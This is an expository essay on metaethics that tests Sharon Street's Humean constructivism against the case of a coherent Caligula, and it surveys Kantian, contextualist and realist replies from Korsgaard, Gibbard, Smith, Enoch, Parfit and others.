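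This seems right about Indy, but it doesn't show that the third man is incoherent. He treats two identical pains differently because of the day of the week. That would be a mistake by his own standards if he believed that the day makes no difference to whether pain matters, but he believes that it does. Almost every real person has thousands of other judgments about pain that would count against such an exception. Street can therefore say that a real person with this attitude would nearly always have reason to give it up, and that someone with none of those other judgments would have reason to choose the agony.

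Street has more trouble saying what reasons the third man has once he is in the machine. He is in agony and desperate for it to stop, but he also wrongly believes it is Wednesday. Street's theory corrects for factual errors, and once we correct this one, his settled view is that the pain doesn't matter, so he seems to have no reason to want it to stop. She could avoid this conclusion by saying that his dislike of the pain is also one of his attitudes and gives him a reason while it lasts. But then what he values on Tuesday conflicts with what he valued on Sunday, which makes his case another version of the man who switches at midnight. The case is easier for Sobel, who thinks that being in agony includes wanting it to end. On his principle, the man already has a reason on Sunday to avoid the machine.

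### What we can say and do about Caligula

On Street's view, a coherent Caligula has no reason to stop torturing people. Most other people still have reason to stop him, because their reasons follow from their own values and they would hate to see anyone tortured. These claims are compatible, just as two chess players can each have reason to win.

Barros explains why we don't need Caligula's agreement before trying to stop him. Trying to stop someone is an action, so whether a person has reason to do it depends on her own values, not on those of the man she is trying to stop. This also answers the philosopher Paul Boghossian, who asks why anyone would try to change another person's mind if she thought his standards were just as correct as her own. She would do it because she cares about what he is going to do.

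Blaming Caligula is harder. We usually blame people for failing to do what they had reason to do. Bernard Williams pointed out that blame can also work on someone who had no such reason, if he wants the respect of the people blaming him. Being blamed reminds him of that wish and may give him a reason to behave better. A coherent Caligula doesn't want anyone's respect. Barros borrows what Elinor Mason calls detached blame, which is partly for the benefit of other people, because by condemning Caligula we show one another what we stand for.

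This leaves us treating Caligula much as we would treat a dangerous animal. Barros uses P. F. Strawson's distinction between two attitudes to other people. In ordinary relationships we argue with people, resent what they do and expect them to respond to reasons. Sometimes we step back and treat a person as something to manage. Strawson says we can fight and even negotiate with someone we regard this way, but we can't reason with him. Barros thinks disagreement with a coherent Caligula eventually leads us to take this second attitude towards him.

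He suggests that our reactions depend on how much the other person's behaviour interferes with what we value, and that this is why distant wrongdoers bother us less. That can't be the whole explanation, because people still think that what Caligula did was terrible, though he died in AD 41 and can't interfere with anybody. Detached blame explains why we go on saying so, but most people who say it mean to describe Caligula rather than themselves.

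### Whether "immoral" still carries any authority

Street can also call Caligula immoral. Perhaps nobody who understands the word could deny that it applies to him, but that wouldn't settle whether he has reason to stop. She tells us to set aside any strong linguistic intuitions we have about what counts as a moral reason when we ask what someone has reason to do all things considered. A commenter on exapologist's *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home*, a blog post about her work, reports this as the seventh lesson of her 2009 paper.

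The commenter sees three ways to combine this with the rest of Street's theory:

- Moral truths are independent of everyone's attitudes and are also truths about value. This is realism, which Street rejects.
- Moral truths depend on attitudes, like all other truths about value. The commenter finds this implausible, because Caligula and aliens who hunt people would not be morally good whatever anyone's attitudes were.
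- Moral truths are independent of attitudes, but they are not truths about value in Street's sense.

The commenter thinks constructivists are left with the last of these and would need to explain how humans came to track moral truths. This may be easier than it sounds. If "immoral" means something like "seriously harms others without their consent", then people find out what is immoral the same way they find out what is harmful, which is no more mysterious than finding out whether a car is illegally parked.

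The comparison with parking also shows why many philosophers dislike this solution. A driver can agree that he has parked illegally and ask why he should care, and Caligula can ask the same about morality. On Street's view, we may have no truthful answer to give him. These philosophers expect moral criticism to have more authority than parking rules. Bagnoli argues that formal versions of Humean constructivism can't make sense of ethical judgments that claim authority over everyone. For example, when we say that nobody may torture people for fun, we don't usually exempt people who would disagree.

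Street has to accept this loss in Caligula's case. It is smaller than it first appears, because other people usually have values that give them reason to avoid immorality, so moral criticism has authority over them. Realism would also make no practical difference to Caligula, since he would ignore the realist too. But the realist can still say that Caligula is ignoring a truth about what he has reason to do, and many people mean exactly that when they call him wrong.

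Barros offers some evidence that ordinary people are more tolerant than this. In several experiments, participants often denied that at least one side in a moral disagreement had to be wrong, and in one study they did so more readily when the two sides came from very different cultures. Barros suggests that people might not think Caligula is wrong either, since he is about as distant from us as anyone could be. This inference is weak because participants may have assumed that an unfamiliar culture has circumstances that make its customs sensible, and Caligula has no such circumstances. A large minority also insisted that one side must be wrong.

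### Contextualism about disagreeing with Caligula

Suppose Caligula says it is right to make others suffer as much as possible, and a senator replies that it isn't. If neither has made a mistake by his own standards, it isn't clear what they are disagreeing about. Barros turns to the philosophy of language for an answer.

He first considers whether the senator and Caligula might be arguing about how to use a word, as people sometimes do when they seem to be arguing about facts. This could happen, but only if the two were talking to each other, and most people who disagree with Caligula will never talk to him. It also doesn't seem to be what the senator has in mind.

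Contextualists say that the truth of a moral claim depends partly on the context in which someone makes it. According to indexical contextualism, "right" works like "today". If one person says on Monday that today is sunny and another says on Tuesday that today is not sunny, they don't contradict each other. Similarly, Caligula means that torture is right by his standard, and the senator means that it isn't right by the senator's standard. Both are correct, and they don't disagree. Boghossian adds that these are no longer moral claims, since they only describe what each man's standard implies. Barros says that Street assumes this theory in unpublished work, and he thinks she should give it up.

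He prefers non-indexical contextualism, on which the speaker's standard determines whether a claim is true but doesn't change what the sentence means. The senator therefore denies exactly what Caligula asserts, yet each is correct by the standard that applies to him. The philosopher Max Kölbel calls this a faultless disagreement. John MacFarlane's assessor relativism instead evaluates a claim by the standard of whoever is judging it.

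| Theory | What Caligula's "torture is right" means | Whose standard decides whether it is true | Does the senator contradict him? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indexical contextualism | Torture is right by my standard | Caligula's, as part of the meaning | No |
| Non-indexical contextualism | Torture is right | Caligula's, because he is speaking | Yes, and both can be correct |
| Assessor relativism | Torture is right | That of anyone who judges the claim | Yes, and nobody can judge both correct |

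Boghossian argues that faultless disagreement is impossible. If the senator judges that torture isn't right, he must also judge that it is true that torture isn't right, and therefore false that torture is right. Anyone who believes something false is making a mistake, so the senator has to think that Caligula is making one.

Barros gives two replies. The first uses Berit Brogaard's distinction between calling a claim true and calling someone's utterance of it true. If John was a firefighter from 1990 to 2000, someone who said "John is a firefighter" in 1995 said something true, but we can't conclude that John is a firefighter now. Similarly, the senator can say that Caligula's utterance was true in Caligula's context without agreeing that torture is right. The second reply is that the senator can call Caligula's belief false but "accurate", meaning true by Caligula's own standard.

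These replies make the position consistent, but they don't help the senator much. He already knew that Caligula's beliefs fit Caligula's own standard, since that is what makes Caligula coherent, so calling them accurate tells him nothing new. He wanted to know whether he could say that Caligula had gone wrong in a way that doesn't depend on who is speaking, and on this theory he can't.

Assessor relativism lets a critic of Caligula say that Caligula's claim is false without deferring to Caligula's standard, and some philosophers prefer it for this reason. Caligula can say the same about the critic's claim. Barros rejects assessor relativism partly because the truth of a claim would change with each new person who judged it. He also thinks non-indexical contextualism fits constructivism better, because constructivists assess an agent's values and actions from that agent's own perspective.

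That match is looser than Barros suggests, because on Street's view the agent's values determine what he has reason to do, whoever is speaking. So if the senator says that Caligula has reason to stop, the senator is wrong. Contextualism can allow faultless disagreement about whether torture is right, but not about what Caligula has reason to do, which was the part of Street's theory that people found hard to accept.

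Relying on the speaker's standard also creates a problem. In *How Relativism Got Meta*, Sepielli asks why right and wrong should depend on the preferences of whoever is speaking. The speaker might have terrible judgment, like the uncle Sepielli imagines, who gives a boy a poster of an actor in a hot tub. The speaker might also be far removed from anything that matters in the case, as we are when we discuss the guards who killed Caligula. Street's account of reasons avoids this complaint because the guards' reasons depend on their own values, not ours.

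## The Kantian reply that full coherence leads everyone to morality

Kantian constructivists agree with Street that reasons come from the standpoint of someone who values things, but they think she has overlooked a commitment that every such standpoint contains. If they are right, anyone like Caligula has conflicting values and so isn't fully coherent, even if he reflects too little to notice the conflict.

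### Korsgaard's argument

Korsgaard gave the best-known version of this reply in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She starts with the idea that a hungry animal just gets food, while a hungry person can notice her hunger and ask whether it is really a reason to eat. Once she has asked, she needs an answer before she can act.

Stern, in *The Value of Humanity*, treats what follows as a transcendental argument, which starts from something we cannot give up and works back to whatever makes it possible. Here the starting point is acting for reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example that helps, a woman called Camille who values herself as an artist, a French citizen and Auguste's lover. With Camille as the agent, the argument goes roughly like this:

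1. Camille acts for reasons, so when she spends a day teaching her pupils, she treats this as worth doing.
2. She can ask what makes it worth doing. It isn't enough that she wants to, because she can also ask whether that desire is a reason.
3. She can answer that she is an artist and that artists owe this to their pupils. Korsgaard calls such a role a practical identity, a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living.
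4. She can then ask why she should go on valuing herself as an artist. She might appeal to another of her roles, but she can question that one too.
5. She can't do without roles altogether, because she would then have no reasons and couldn't act. She needs them because she is a reflective creature who has to choose her ends. In treating any role as important, she therefore treats being this kind of creature as important.
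6. So she values her own humanity, which here means her capacity to set ends by reasoning.
7. Other people have the same capacity, so consistency requires her to value humanity in them as well.

Nobody who values other people's humanity can treat them as material for torture. According to Kerstein (2001), Korsgaard thinks that people who deny that humanity is valuable are left with complete practical scepticism, the view that nobody has any reason to do anything. On this view, Caligula can't escape morality by denying that humanity matters, because he would also lose his reason to torture people.

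The argument is attractive because it seems to require so few assumptions. It starts from setting ends and acting on them, which even Caligula does, rather than from a moral claim such as that kindness is good or suffering is bad.

Critics have often objected to steps 5 and 6 that Camille's humanity could be the source of all the value in her life without having value itself, just as a priest can marry a couple without being married himself. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard (2021) answers that we normally show that we value people by treating what they care about as worth caring about. Camille treats her own interests as worth pursuing simply because they are hers, and on this account, to do that is to value herself. So Korsgaard no longer needs the general principle that whatever gives value must have it.

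This is a good answer to the priest example, but it covers only people who pursue their interests because those interests are their own. It also leaves open whether a person who values herself in this way must value anybody else.

### From my humanity to yours

As *Valuing humanity* notes, Korsgaard recognizes that step 7 needs its own argument, because the earlier steps show only that a person must value her own humanity.

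In her discussion of Kant, Korsgaard argues that a free person must act on some law she gives herself, but that this doesn't settle whose interests the law covers. Someone whose law is to act on the desire of the moment is what Korsgaard, borrowing from Harry Frankfurt, calls a wanton. If the law covers the interests of her whole life, she is some kind of egoist. Only a law that covers all rational beings is the moral law. The wanton and the egoist have laws too, so Korsgaard needs to show that they have chosen the wrong ones.

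Gibbard (1999), in *Morality as consistency in living*, uses Caligula to argue that consistency can't do this. Caligula has one policy, and he can follow it in every situation without ever having to make an exception. To see how he can accept steps 1 to 6 and stop there, compare two claims:

- Everyone must value his own humanity.
- Everyone must value everyone's humanity.

Consistency may well commit Caligula to accepting that if his ability to set ends gives him reason to value himself, his victims' ability to set ends gives them reason to value themselves. But he can accept this and go on torturing them, just as a bidder at an auction can admit that her rival has an equally good reason to want the painting and keep bidding.

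Korsgaard replies that reasons are public, so no reason has force only for the person who has it. She models this on Wittgenstein's argument that a private language is impossible because a word only one person could understand would have no meaning, since nothing would distinguish using it correctly from merely seeming to. Korsgaard thinks reasons, like meanings, exist between people. Suppose a stranger is tormenting you and you ask how he would like it if someone did that to him. If he understands you, he can't hear your words as mere noise. He can carry on, but only by ignoring a reason you have given him.

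This describes ordinary people well, and it may explain why torturers often avoid talking to their victims. But Caligula can understand every word the victim says without acquiring a reason to stop. He knows that the victim wants the pain to end and has a reason to want this. To him, the plea is evidence that the torture is working. We can say that he isn't really having a conversation with the victim, but he doesn't contradict himself by refusing to have one.

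Onora O'Neill instead begins with people who have to share a world without instinct or providence to coordinate them in advance. Their reasoning has to use principles that others can follow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she infers that they can't coherently share a principle that would destroy the agency of some of them, and this rules out injury, coercion and deceit.

Her test rules out ordinary cheating, because the cheat relies on other people not cheating. It is less effective against Gibbard's Caligula, who isn't asking for special treatment. He already lets better torturers take over from him, and he would be pleased if everyone adopted his policy, as long as enough people survived to suffer. He would have a reason to organize the torture carefully, since universal torture might otherwise soon leave nobody able to torture.

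Another Kantian, Stephen Engstrom, offers a more modest reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allows that a coherent Caligula is conceivable, but says that general facts about moral feeling and people's dependence on one another rule out a real one. This may be true of every human being who has ever lived. But on this view coherence alone does not lead to morality, because a creature without such feelings or needs could still be coherent.

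### Street's reply in "Coming to Terms with Contingency"

Street's positive case depends on refuting the Kantians. In 2010 she wrote that Humean constructivism is what remains once realism and Kantian constructivism have both failed. In *Coming to Terms with Contingency* (2012), she therefore challenges Korsgaard's argument. She tries to block it before it reaches any conclusion about other people, by denying that an agent must value even her own humanity.

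Street begins with what she calls the standpoint of a valuer as such. It contains only what all valuers share, such as the link between ends and means in the Rome case, and we can't tell from it which ends they have. Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, quotes her 2010 denial that any moral conclusion with real content follows from "the standpoint of normative judgment as such" (p. 370). Similarly, we can't tell which card a woman should play if we know only that she is playing some card game.

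Street also thinks that Korsgaard's regress includes one question too many. Camille can ask whether to remain an artist, and her other values will help her answer. She can question those values too, a few at a time. But if she sets all her values aside at once and asks what to value, Street says the question has no answer, because nothing is left for an answer to follow from. It is like asking whether a tower is taller without saying taller than what. On this view, Camille's questions don't lead her to the value of humanity.

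Street adds a dilemma about the word "must" in "an agent must value her humanity". It could mean that every agent has a reason to value her humanity, whatever else she values. A constructivist can't start from that, since it is a truth about reasons that holds independently of anyone's attitudes. Or it could mean that valuing one's humanity is required to be an agent, as having a child is required to be a parent. But then someone who takes nothing to be a reason is not an agent at all, rather than a bad one, and he has no reason to become one.

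The point about setting aside every value is convincing, but Korsgaard can say that she never asked Camille to do this. Camille keeps her roles throughout the argument, and Korsgaard claims to find the value of humanity already present in them. So the dispute depends on whether caring about a role includes caring about being a creature who needs roles. This seems doubtful in many ordinary cases. If Camille teaches because she cares what happens to her pupils, she may never have valued her own need for a role.

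### Reasons that any end would give

Kantians can also reply to Street's dilemma with a norm she accepts. On her view, someone who must get to Rome has reason to take the only means of getting there. This norm is a truth about what valuing is, yet it gives the traveller a reason, so Street can't say that truths of this kind never give anyone reasons.

Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) supplies the model for the rest of the argument:

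1. Anyone who has an end has reason either to take the necessary means or to give up the end.
2. Some things are necessary means to every end. A person has to be alive to do anything, and she probably also needs a certain amount of freedom.
3. Anyone who has any end at all therefore has reason to secure these things, whatever her end happens to be.

Kantians call reasons categorical when they don't depend on what a person happens to want. The reasons in step 3 are categorical, even though they concern means to ends. Street would lose a norm that her own theory relies on if she rejected the first step, but if she accepts it, she has to admit that some reasons apply to every agent.

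Street can probably accept this easily. Someone who intends to kill himself needs to stay alive only until he has done it, so his reason to live may not last long. Gibbard's Caligula already eats and sleeps to keep up his strength for hurting people, and as emperor he has plenty of freedom, so the argument gives him categorical reasons to do what he is already doing.

To reach morality, Kantians need to add an argument that Caligula must care about the necessary means of other people's agency. Gewirth argues that Caligula claims these means for himself simply because he is an agent, so he must grant that all other agents have the same claim. But Caligula may want freedom only because it helps him cause suffering. In that case, he has a reason to keep his victims alive, since the dead don't suffer, but no reason to want freedom or anything else for them.

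### Markovits and Walden

Julia Markovits defends a related view in *Moral Reason* (2014). She accepts something close to Street's starting point, that a person's reasons must be connected to what that person already values. But she thinks rationality requires more than avoiding contradictions. Roughly, a rational agent must be able to justify her commitments to herself. A man who thinks that only his own humanity matters must therefore identify a difference between himself and everyone else that could explain why only his matters.

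This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks he is objectively more important than other people, but Caligula doesn't have to think so. A mother usually cares more about her own child than about the child next door, without supposing that hers has some special property everybody ought to notice. If she can coherently value her child this way, Caligula can value his own humanity in the same way. Markovits would have to show that Caligula is claiming more than the mother is.

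Street and Korsgaard both distinguish what belongs to practical reasoning as such from the particular things a person happens to value. Walden argues that some influences on action belong to neither group. He imagines a man called Igor who grew up in a culture of honour and challenges anyone who insults him to a duel. At the museum, Igor joins the back of the queue without weighing the advantages of pushing in, because it never occurs to him to do so.

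Walden compares these habits of thought to grammar. English speakers choose what to say but not the grammar they say it in, and they can't change that grammar just by deciding to. He gives the body as another example. Igor reaches for his tea because he has arms and can't move the cup with his mind. Walden argues that such features can be part of a person's practical reason even though they are contingent, and that they can help determine which judgments about reasons are correct for that person.

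This could make real tyrants easier to criticize. An emperor who grew up among other people has absorbed rules he never chose, and some of them may count against what he does. But an agent with a different upbringing or body might lack those rules, so this argument doesn't apply to every possible Caligula. Such rules also don't always favour morality or agreement, since Igor's culture encourages duels. If practical reason differs between societies, people from different societies may disagree even more deeply than Street suggests.

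### Smith's claim that rational agents would want the same things

Michael Smith defends a form of convergence without using Korsgaard's regress. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he holds that a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. Being fully rational requires having the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and desires that are as coherent and unified as she can make them. Smith claims that all fully rational people would agree about what to do in any given circumstances. He thinks this agreement is part of what we mean by a normative reason, so without it there are no normative reasons.

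Smith counts a person's tastes among their circumstances, so his view doesn't require everyone to like the same drinks. If you prefer wine and your friend prefers beer, fully rational people can all agree that you should go to the wine bar and your friend to the pub.

In "Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?" (1999), David Sobel argues that Smith hasn't given us adequate grounds to expect such agreement. Smith's treatment of tastes shows part of the difficulty. If a preference for wine can count as a circumstance, we need to know why a preference for other people's suffering can't. Otherwise everyone might agree that a man with only Caligula's values should torture people, and that kind of convergence wouldn't support morality. Smith needs to say which preferences are circumstances and which ones rational people would correct, and he can't draw the line just to get the moral result.

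Smith's best evidence is that argument has changed people's moral views and sometimes brought them to agree, for example about slavery. But those people were all human and had a great deal in common, so their agreement is some evidence of what humans would accept after reflection, and much weaker evidence of what every possible rational agent would accept.

In later work, Smith argues that an ideal agent would want to help others exercise their rational capacities and to avoid interfering with those capacities. He tries to derive these desires from coherence. Including them in his description of an ideal agent would be what Sobel calls substantive idealization, and it would guarantee agreement by definition. Roughly, Smith says that someone who reasons over time depends on her later self not to sabotage her thinking, so coherence requires her to want her later self to cooperate. He then extends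 this concern to other agents. That extension has the same problem as step 7 of Korsgaard's argument, because Caligula needs his own future cooperation far more than he needs his victims' freedom to think.

### Why anyone should care about being an agent

Suppose Korsgaard shows that valuing humanity is part of being an agent. In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), David Enoch asks why this should matter to anyone. He imagines a "shmagent", who does something very like acting but doesn't accept what Kantians say agency requires. If we tell the shmagent that he isn't really an agent, he can reply that we may call him whatever we like, and ask what reason he has to be an agent rather than a shmagent.

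Silverstein (2012), in *Inescapability and Normativity*, explains why the challenge is serious. When we say that people ought not to harm others for fun, we mean that some standard forbids it and that this standard has authority over them. Golf clubs have standards too, but people who don't belong can ignore them.

Philosophers who derive norms from what agency involves, such as David Velleman and Luca Ferrero, answer that only agents can ask what reason there is to be an agent, so a shmagent who asks is already an agent. Agency differs in this way from a golf club, whose members can leave and still ask for reasons. Enoch grants that we can't escape agency but denies that this gives its rules any authority. He thinks someone who can't leave a game may still play it half-heartedly and reject its aims.

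Suppose someone locks you in a room and makes you play chess. You may have no reason to care about checkmate, but only because you have other concerns, such as getting out, by which to judge the game. Nobody has concerns outside agency by which to judge agency, so Velleman and others deny that the shmagent's demand for a reason to be an agent is a genuine question. This seems a fair defence against that demand, but it doesn't show that agency includes morality. Velleman thinks that the norms of agency may favour morality but don't require it, and Ferrero concluded in 2019 that the appeal to agency's inescapability works better as a defence than as a foundation for morality.

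Street needs a defence of this kind as much as Korsgaard does. She also derives reasons from what valuing involves, so a critic could ask her why anybody should be a valuer. Her objection to Korsgaard is therefore different from Enoch's. She agrees that reasons can arise from an agent's standpoint, but denies that a reason to value humanity arises from every agent's standpoint. Caligula isn't a shmagent, since he sets an end and takes the means to it with unusual dedication.

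Caligula's efficiency creates another difficulty for Korsgaard. If following moral principles is part of acting, it seems that nobody could act immorally, because a person who broke the principles wouldn't be acting. Korsgaard replies that agents have to be trying to follow the principles, but may do it badly. She compares a bad agent to a house with a leaking roof, which is still a house but a defective one. She can say the same about a mafioso who lives by a code of honour but can't justify it by principles that apply to everyone. But we know the house is defective because we know that houses are for shelter. Unless we already accept that agents are for acting on principles that apply to everyone, it is hard to say what is defective about Caligula's agency when his plans always work.

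### Whether anything follows from every standpoint

In 2016 Street herself claimed that one conclusion, constructivism, holds from every standpoint. Guardo says this gives her Humean theory a Kantian basis. He offers Shannon, the believer who rejects conclusions that would depress her, as a counterexample to Street's claim.

Street could answer, as Korsgaard would, that Shannon isn't a believer. Guardo finds this implausible. Shannon usually follows her evidence, so she is an odd believer rather than someone with no beliefs. He adds that the evolutionary argument also relies on preferring simpler scientific hypotheses, and that people can obviously have beliefs without that preference. Since Street thinks an agent can lack moral values, it is hard for her to insist that a believer must have scientific ones.

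Street had wanted the universal claim partly to avoid an objection. If judgments about reasons are true only relative to some standpoint, and constructivism is such a judgment, then it too is true only relative to some standpoint. A realist could reply that it isn't true relative to her own. Guardo thinks Street can avoid this more easily by denying that constructivism is a judgment about reasons in the relevant sense. It is a view about how to evaluate claims about what people should do, and it doesn't itself prescribe any action. It does affect which of those claims are true, but so do many ordinary facts, such as Guardo's liking for chocolate, without which he would have had no reason to eat his chocolate cookies.

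Street has also explored a different route from every standpoint to ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she suggests that all agents might face the same problem, that anyone attached to things can lose them, and that morality might be its best solution. Drawing on Buddhism, she describes a standpoint of pure awareness, from which a person no longer identifies with any particular point of view and so is no longer vulnerable to loss. She connects this standpoint with compassion.

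Caligula can lose what he cares about, since victims die or escape. But Gibbard's Caligula would think pure awareness a poor solution, because it would loosen his attachment to the only thing he values. A pill that made him stop valuing suffering would also protect him from disappointment, but he would have no reason to take it. The proposal is more promising for people who already mind their own distress and would like to be free of it.

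### The step Caligula has to reject

A coherent Caligula could reject Korsgaard's argument at either of two steps, depending on which Caligula we imagine. The one who tortures people for fun cares about his own enjoyment and thinks it worth pursuing because it is his, so he values himself by Korsgaard's account of valuing a person. He can accept the argument through step 6, but he has to reject step 7 by denying that what gives him reason to value his own humanity also gives him reason to value yours.

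Gibbard's Caligula has to reject step 5. He simply treats other people's suffering as worth causing, not because he wants it or because it suits his role as emperor, and he is willing to die if his death would cause enough grief. Korsgaard would ask what makes suffering worth causing. He can't say that it has this value independently of anyone's attitudes, because that is realism, and she thinks the only remaining answer is that he gave it value by choosing it. Street thinks he can refuse to answer, because a person questions one of his values from the standpoint of the others, and Gibbard gave Caligula no other values.

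## The realist reply that some coherent values are still mistaken

Realists can grant that Caligula's values are perfectly coherent and still say that he is wrong, just as a detective can have a consistent theory and arrest the wrong man. The best-known recent defender of this reply is Derek Parfit, who devoted much of *On What Matters* (two volumes in 2011 and a third in 2017) to arguing that some things matter whatever anyone thinks of them.

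Parfit eventually called his view Non-Realist Cognitivism. He thought truths about reasons are like mathematical truths, and no strange part of reality has to make them true. He still counts as a normative realist, since he didn't think these truths depend on anyone's attitudes.

### Parfit's argument from agony

Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, says that his main objection to views like Street's doesn't depend on anyone having odd desires, though readers often take it to be his example of the man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays. Suppose we remember being burnt or whipped. It seems obvious that what this was like gives us a reason to want never to go through it again. But subjectivists have to deny this. They can say that we know from the memory what to expect, but not that the awfulness of the pain is itself a reason to want to avoid it, even if every human being does want to avoid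 it.

Julia Markovits replied that a desire can be justified by fitting into a coherent web of other desires, as some philosophers think beliefs are justified by fitting together. Parfit thinks the comparison fails because at least one of two conflicting beliefs must be mistaken, whereas two desires conflict when we can't satisfy both. Someone who wants to save one stranger's life and another stranger's sight, and has time for only one, has made no mistake in wanting both. Parfit adds that coherence is the wrong kind of explanation. We have reason to want to avoid agony because we would be having sensations that we intensely dislike, and it would be odd to say that we have this reason because wanting to avoid agony makes our desires more coherent.

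Street would find it hard to satisfy Parfit if he asked her what supports a person's wish to avoid agony. She can only point to more of that person's attitudes, such as plans for the week or a dislike of being helpless. Parfit wants an answer that would still be available if the person lacked those attitudes.

However, Parfit himself explains agony partly by an attitude, since he says it consists of sensations that the person intensely dislikes. His example therefore directly supports only the claim that what someone will dislike later gives her a reason now, whether or not she cares about it now. Sobel accepts that claim and is still a subjectivist. Parfit also needs it to be true, independently of what anyone values, that intense dislike gives people reasons. This is plausible, but Street denies it, and remembering the pain of being whipped doesn't show whether she is right.

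Caligula's case needs a further step, because the agony is somebody else's. Parfit thought that everyone has reason to prevent pain, and he couldn't see how torturing people for fun could fail to be wrong. Julia Driver, who defends a form of Humean constructivism, objected that it is arbitrary to call agony bad if nobody can explain why. Parfit answered that nobody can explain why a statement can't be both wholly true and wholly false, and that this is no reason to doubt the principle. That is a fair defence of leaving some claims unexplained. But people who reject that principle of logic soon have trouble saying anything definite, while Caligula can deny that his victims' pain matters and still plan and act without difficulty.

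Parfit also argues that Hume himself really believed that people have reasons to care about some things more than others. In one of his most quoted passages, Hume says it isn't contrary to reason to prefer what one admits is one's lesser good. But elsewhere he says that no quality in human nature causes "more fatal errors in our conduct" than our habit of preferring small benefits soon to larger ones later. Parfit concludes that Hume forgot his real belief when he wrote the famous passage. Street can explain why this preference is an error without relying on that belief, since most people who take the small benefit later regret it and already have other values that count against it.

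### The exchange between Street and Parfit

Parfit's *Normativity* (2006) begins with a story about a young Swiss guest of the philosopher R. M. Hare. After reading Camus, the guest concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare suggested that he ask what the word "matters" is for. Hare thought people use it to express concern, and his guest was plainly concerned about many things. Parfit didn't find this reassuring, because nihilists accept that people care about things but deny that anyone has a reason to.

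Street sides more with Hare in "Nothing 'Really' Matters, but That's Not What Matters" (2017). She agrees that nothing matters in Parfit's sense, which is independent of everyone's attitudes, but doesn't think we lose anything we need. She thinks Parfit conflates two claims. She accepts that there are truths about what matters and that we have some idea what they are, but denies that these truths would hold whatever anyone valued. So when Parfit says "if even agony doesn't matter, nothing matters", she can reply that agony matters a great deal to nearly everybody, and that this is enough to give them reasons.

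Sepielli's *Does Anything Really Matter?*, a review of the collection containing Street's essay, describes her other replies. Parfit had accused Bernard Williams of changing the subject by using "a reason" to mean something that would motivate a person after informed deliberation. Street recommends setting aside the meaning of the word and treating Williams's view as a claim about which reasons people have. She also points out that, on a view like hers, anyone can be wrong about what they ought to do. Both points are correct, but the second won't satisfy Parfit, because the person he most wants to call mistaken has already corrected every error of that kind.

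In the third volume of *On What Matters*, Parfit continued to argue with Street about subjectivism and evolution. According to the review *On What Matters, Volume III*, Parfit was deeply unsettled that people as able as Williams, Gibbard, Street and Nietzsche held views so unlike his own, and he tried to show that much of the disagreement was only apparent. He announced that he had nearly reached agreement with Gibbard and with Peter Railton, who thinks that moral facts are natural facts. The reviewer doubts that this removes the worry, because many other capable philosophers still disagree.

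Parfit held that a truth about reasons stays true even when intelligent people reject it. Disagreement still troubled him greatly because he thought we discover such truths by thinking carefully. If people who think carefully reach opposite conclusions, careful thinking has failed for at least one of them, possibly for Parfit himself.

### Whether evolution could have led people to the truth

Street raises a similar worry in her evolutionary argument, which doesn't mention disagreement. She asks realists why evolved values would match independent truths. Parfit and many other realists answer by appealing to some of those truths. Put simply, they say that pain is bad, that creatures who avoided pain had more descendants, and that selection therefore pushed us towards believing something true. Street calls this kind of answer unacceptable because it assumes the reliability of the judgments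 in question, so it would support them even if they were unreliable.

In *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), Chappell defends the realists by separating two kinds of explanation of why our faculties are reliable. A substantive explanation may use our particular beliefs about the subject, such as the belief that pain is bad. A constitutive explanation must show that our faculties are reliable from the nature of the subject alone. Street demands a constitutive explanation, and Chappell thinks realists can refuse to give one. When we look for the most coherent overall view, we may use everything we believe, and he sees no reason to leave out our most confident beliefs about value.

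Sepielli isn't sure that the demand is so easy to refuse. Street's own theory meets it, because on her view our values partly determine what reasons we have. We also seem able to meet it for ordinary objects, since animals that couldn't detect rocks and cliffs would keep injuring themselves. Without such an explanation for our eyesight, we would trust it less. Sepielli therefore asks Chappell why ethics should be different.

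Street also compares realists to people who are sure they have won a lottery. There are a huge number of coherent sets of values, and at most one matches the independent truth, so it would be surprising if ours were that one. Chappell rejects this comparison too. One weakness is that we know every ticket in a real lottery has the same chance, because we know how the draw works, but we have no such evidence that "agony is good" is as likely to be true as "agony is bad".

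In another reply, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer accept that evolution undermines our confidence that we have special reasons to look after ourselves, but they think a general ability to reason, which was useful to our ancestors in many ways, also lets us recognize impartial moral truths. Sepielli objects that they haven't said enough about how this ability gives us access to such truths. Kantymir (2016) makes a similar complaint about Parfit in *Varieties of Objectivity*, a thesis on Parfit and Street. She finds his appeal to rational intuition of self-evident truths problematic, though she also thinks Street can't explain the authority of moral claims.

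Chappell's defence probably shows that realists may keep their confidence that agony is bad. It helps them less with Caligula, because an equally coherent Caligula can use the same method. He starts with the belief that suffering is worth causing, observes that his upbringing gave him this belief, and concludes that his upbringing led him to the truth. A realist can say that Caligula's starting belief is false, but Caligula could not discover this by using the method.

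### Williamson on water and "good"

Timothy Williamson draws on the philosophy of language to attack Street's claim that no evaluative truths are independent of our attitudes. In *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (2021), he defends the view that we often state mind-independent truths when we talk about what is good or right, and that we know many of them. He repeats the argument in his book *Good as Usual* (2025). But he leaves aside how we know these truths, so his argument doesn't answer the part of Street's dilemma about coincidence.

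On the theory Williamson favours, two sentences state the same fact if they are true in exactly the same possible circumstances. Suppose it is necessarily true that torturing for fun is wrong. Then "torturing for fun is wrong" states the same fact as "7 is prime", because both are true in every possible circumstance. Nobody thinks the fact that 7 is prime depends on our attitudes. Williamson says Street needs a definition of evaluative facts that neither makes realism true so easily nor rules it out by stipulation.

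Williamson's torture example is less damaging than it looks, because Street wouldn't grant that torture is necessarily wrong in a sense that gives everyone a reason to avoid it. Another of his examples, "All good actions are good actions", doesn't need that assumption, but Caligula can agree with it.

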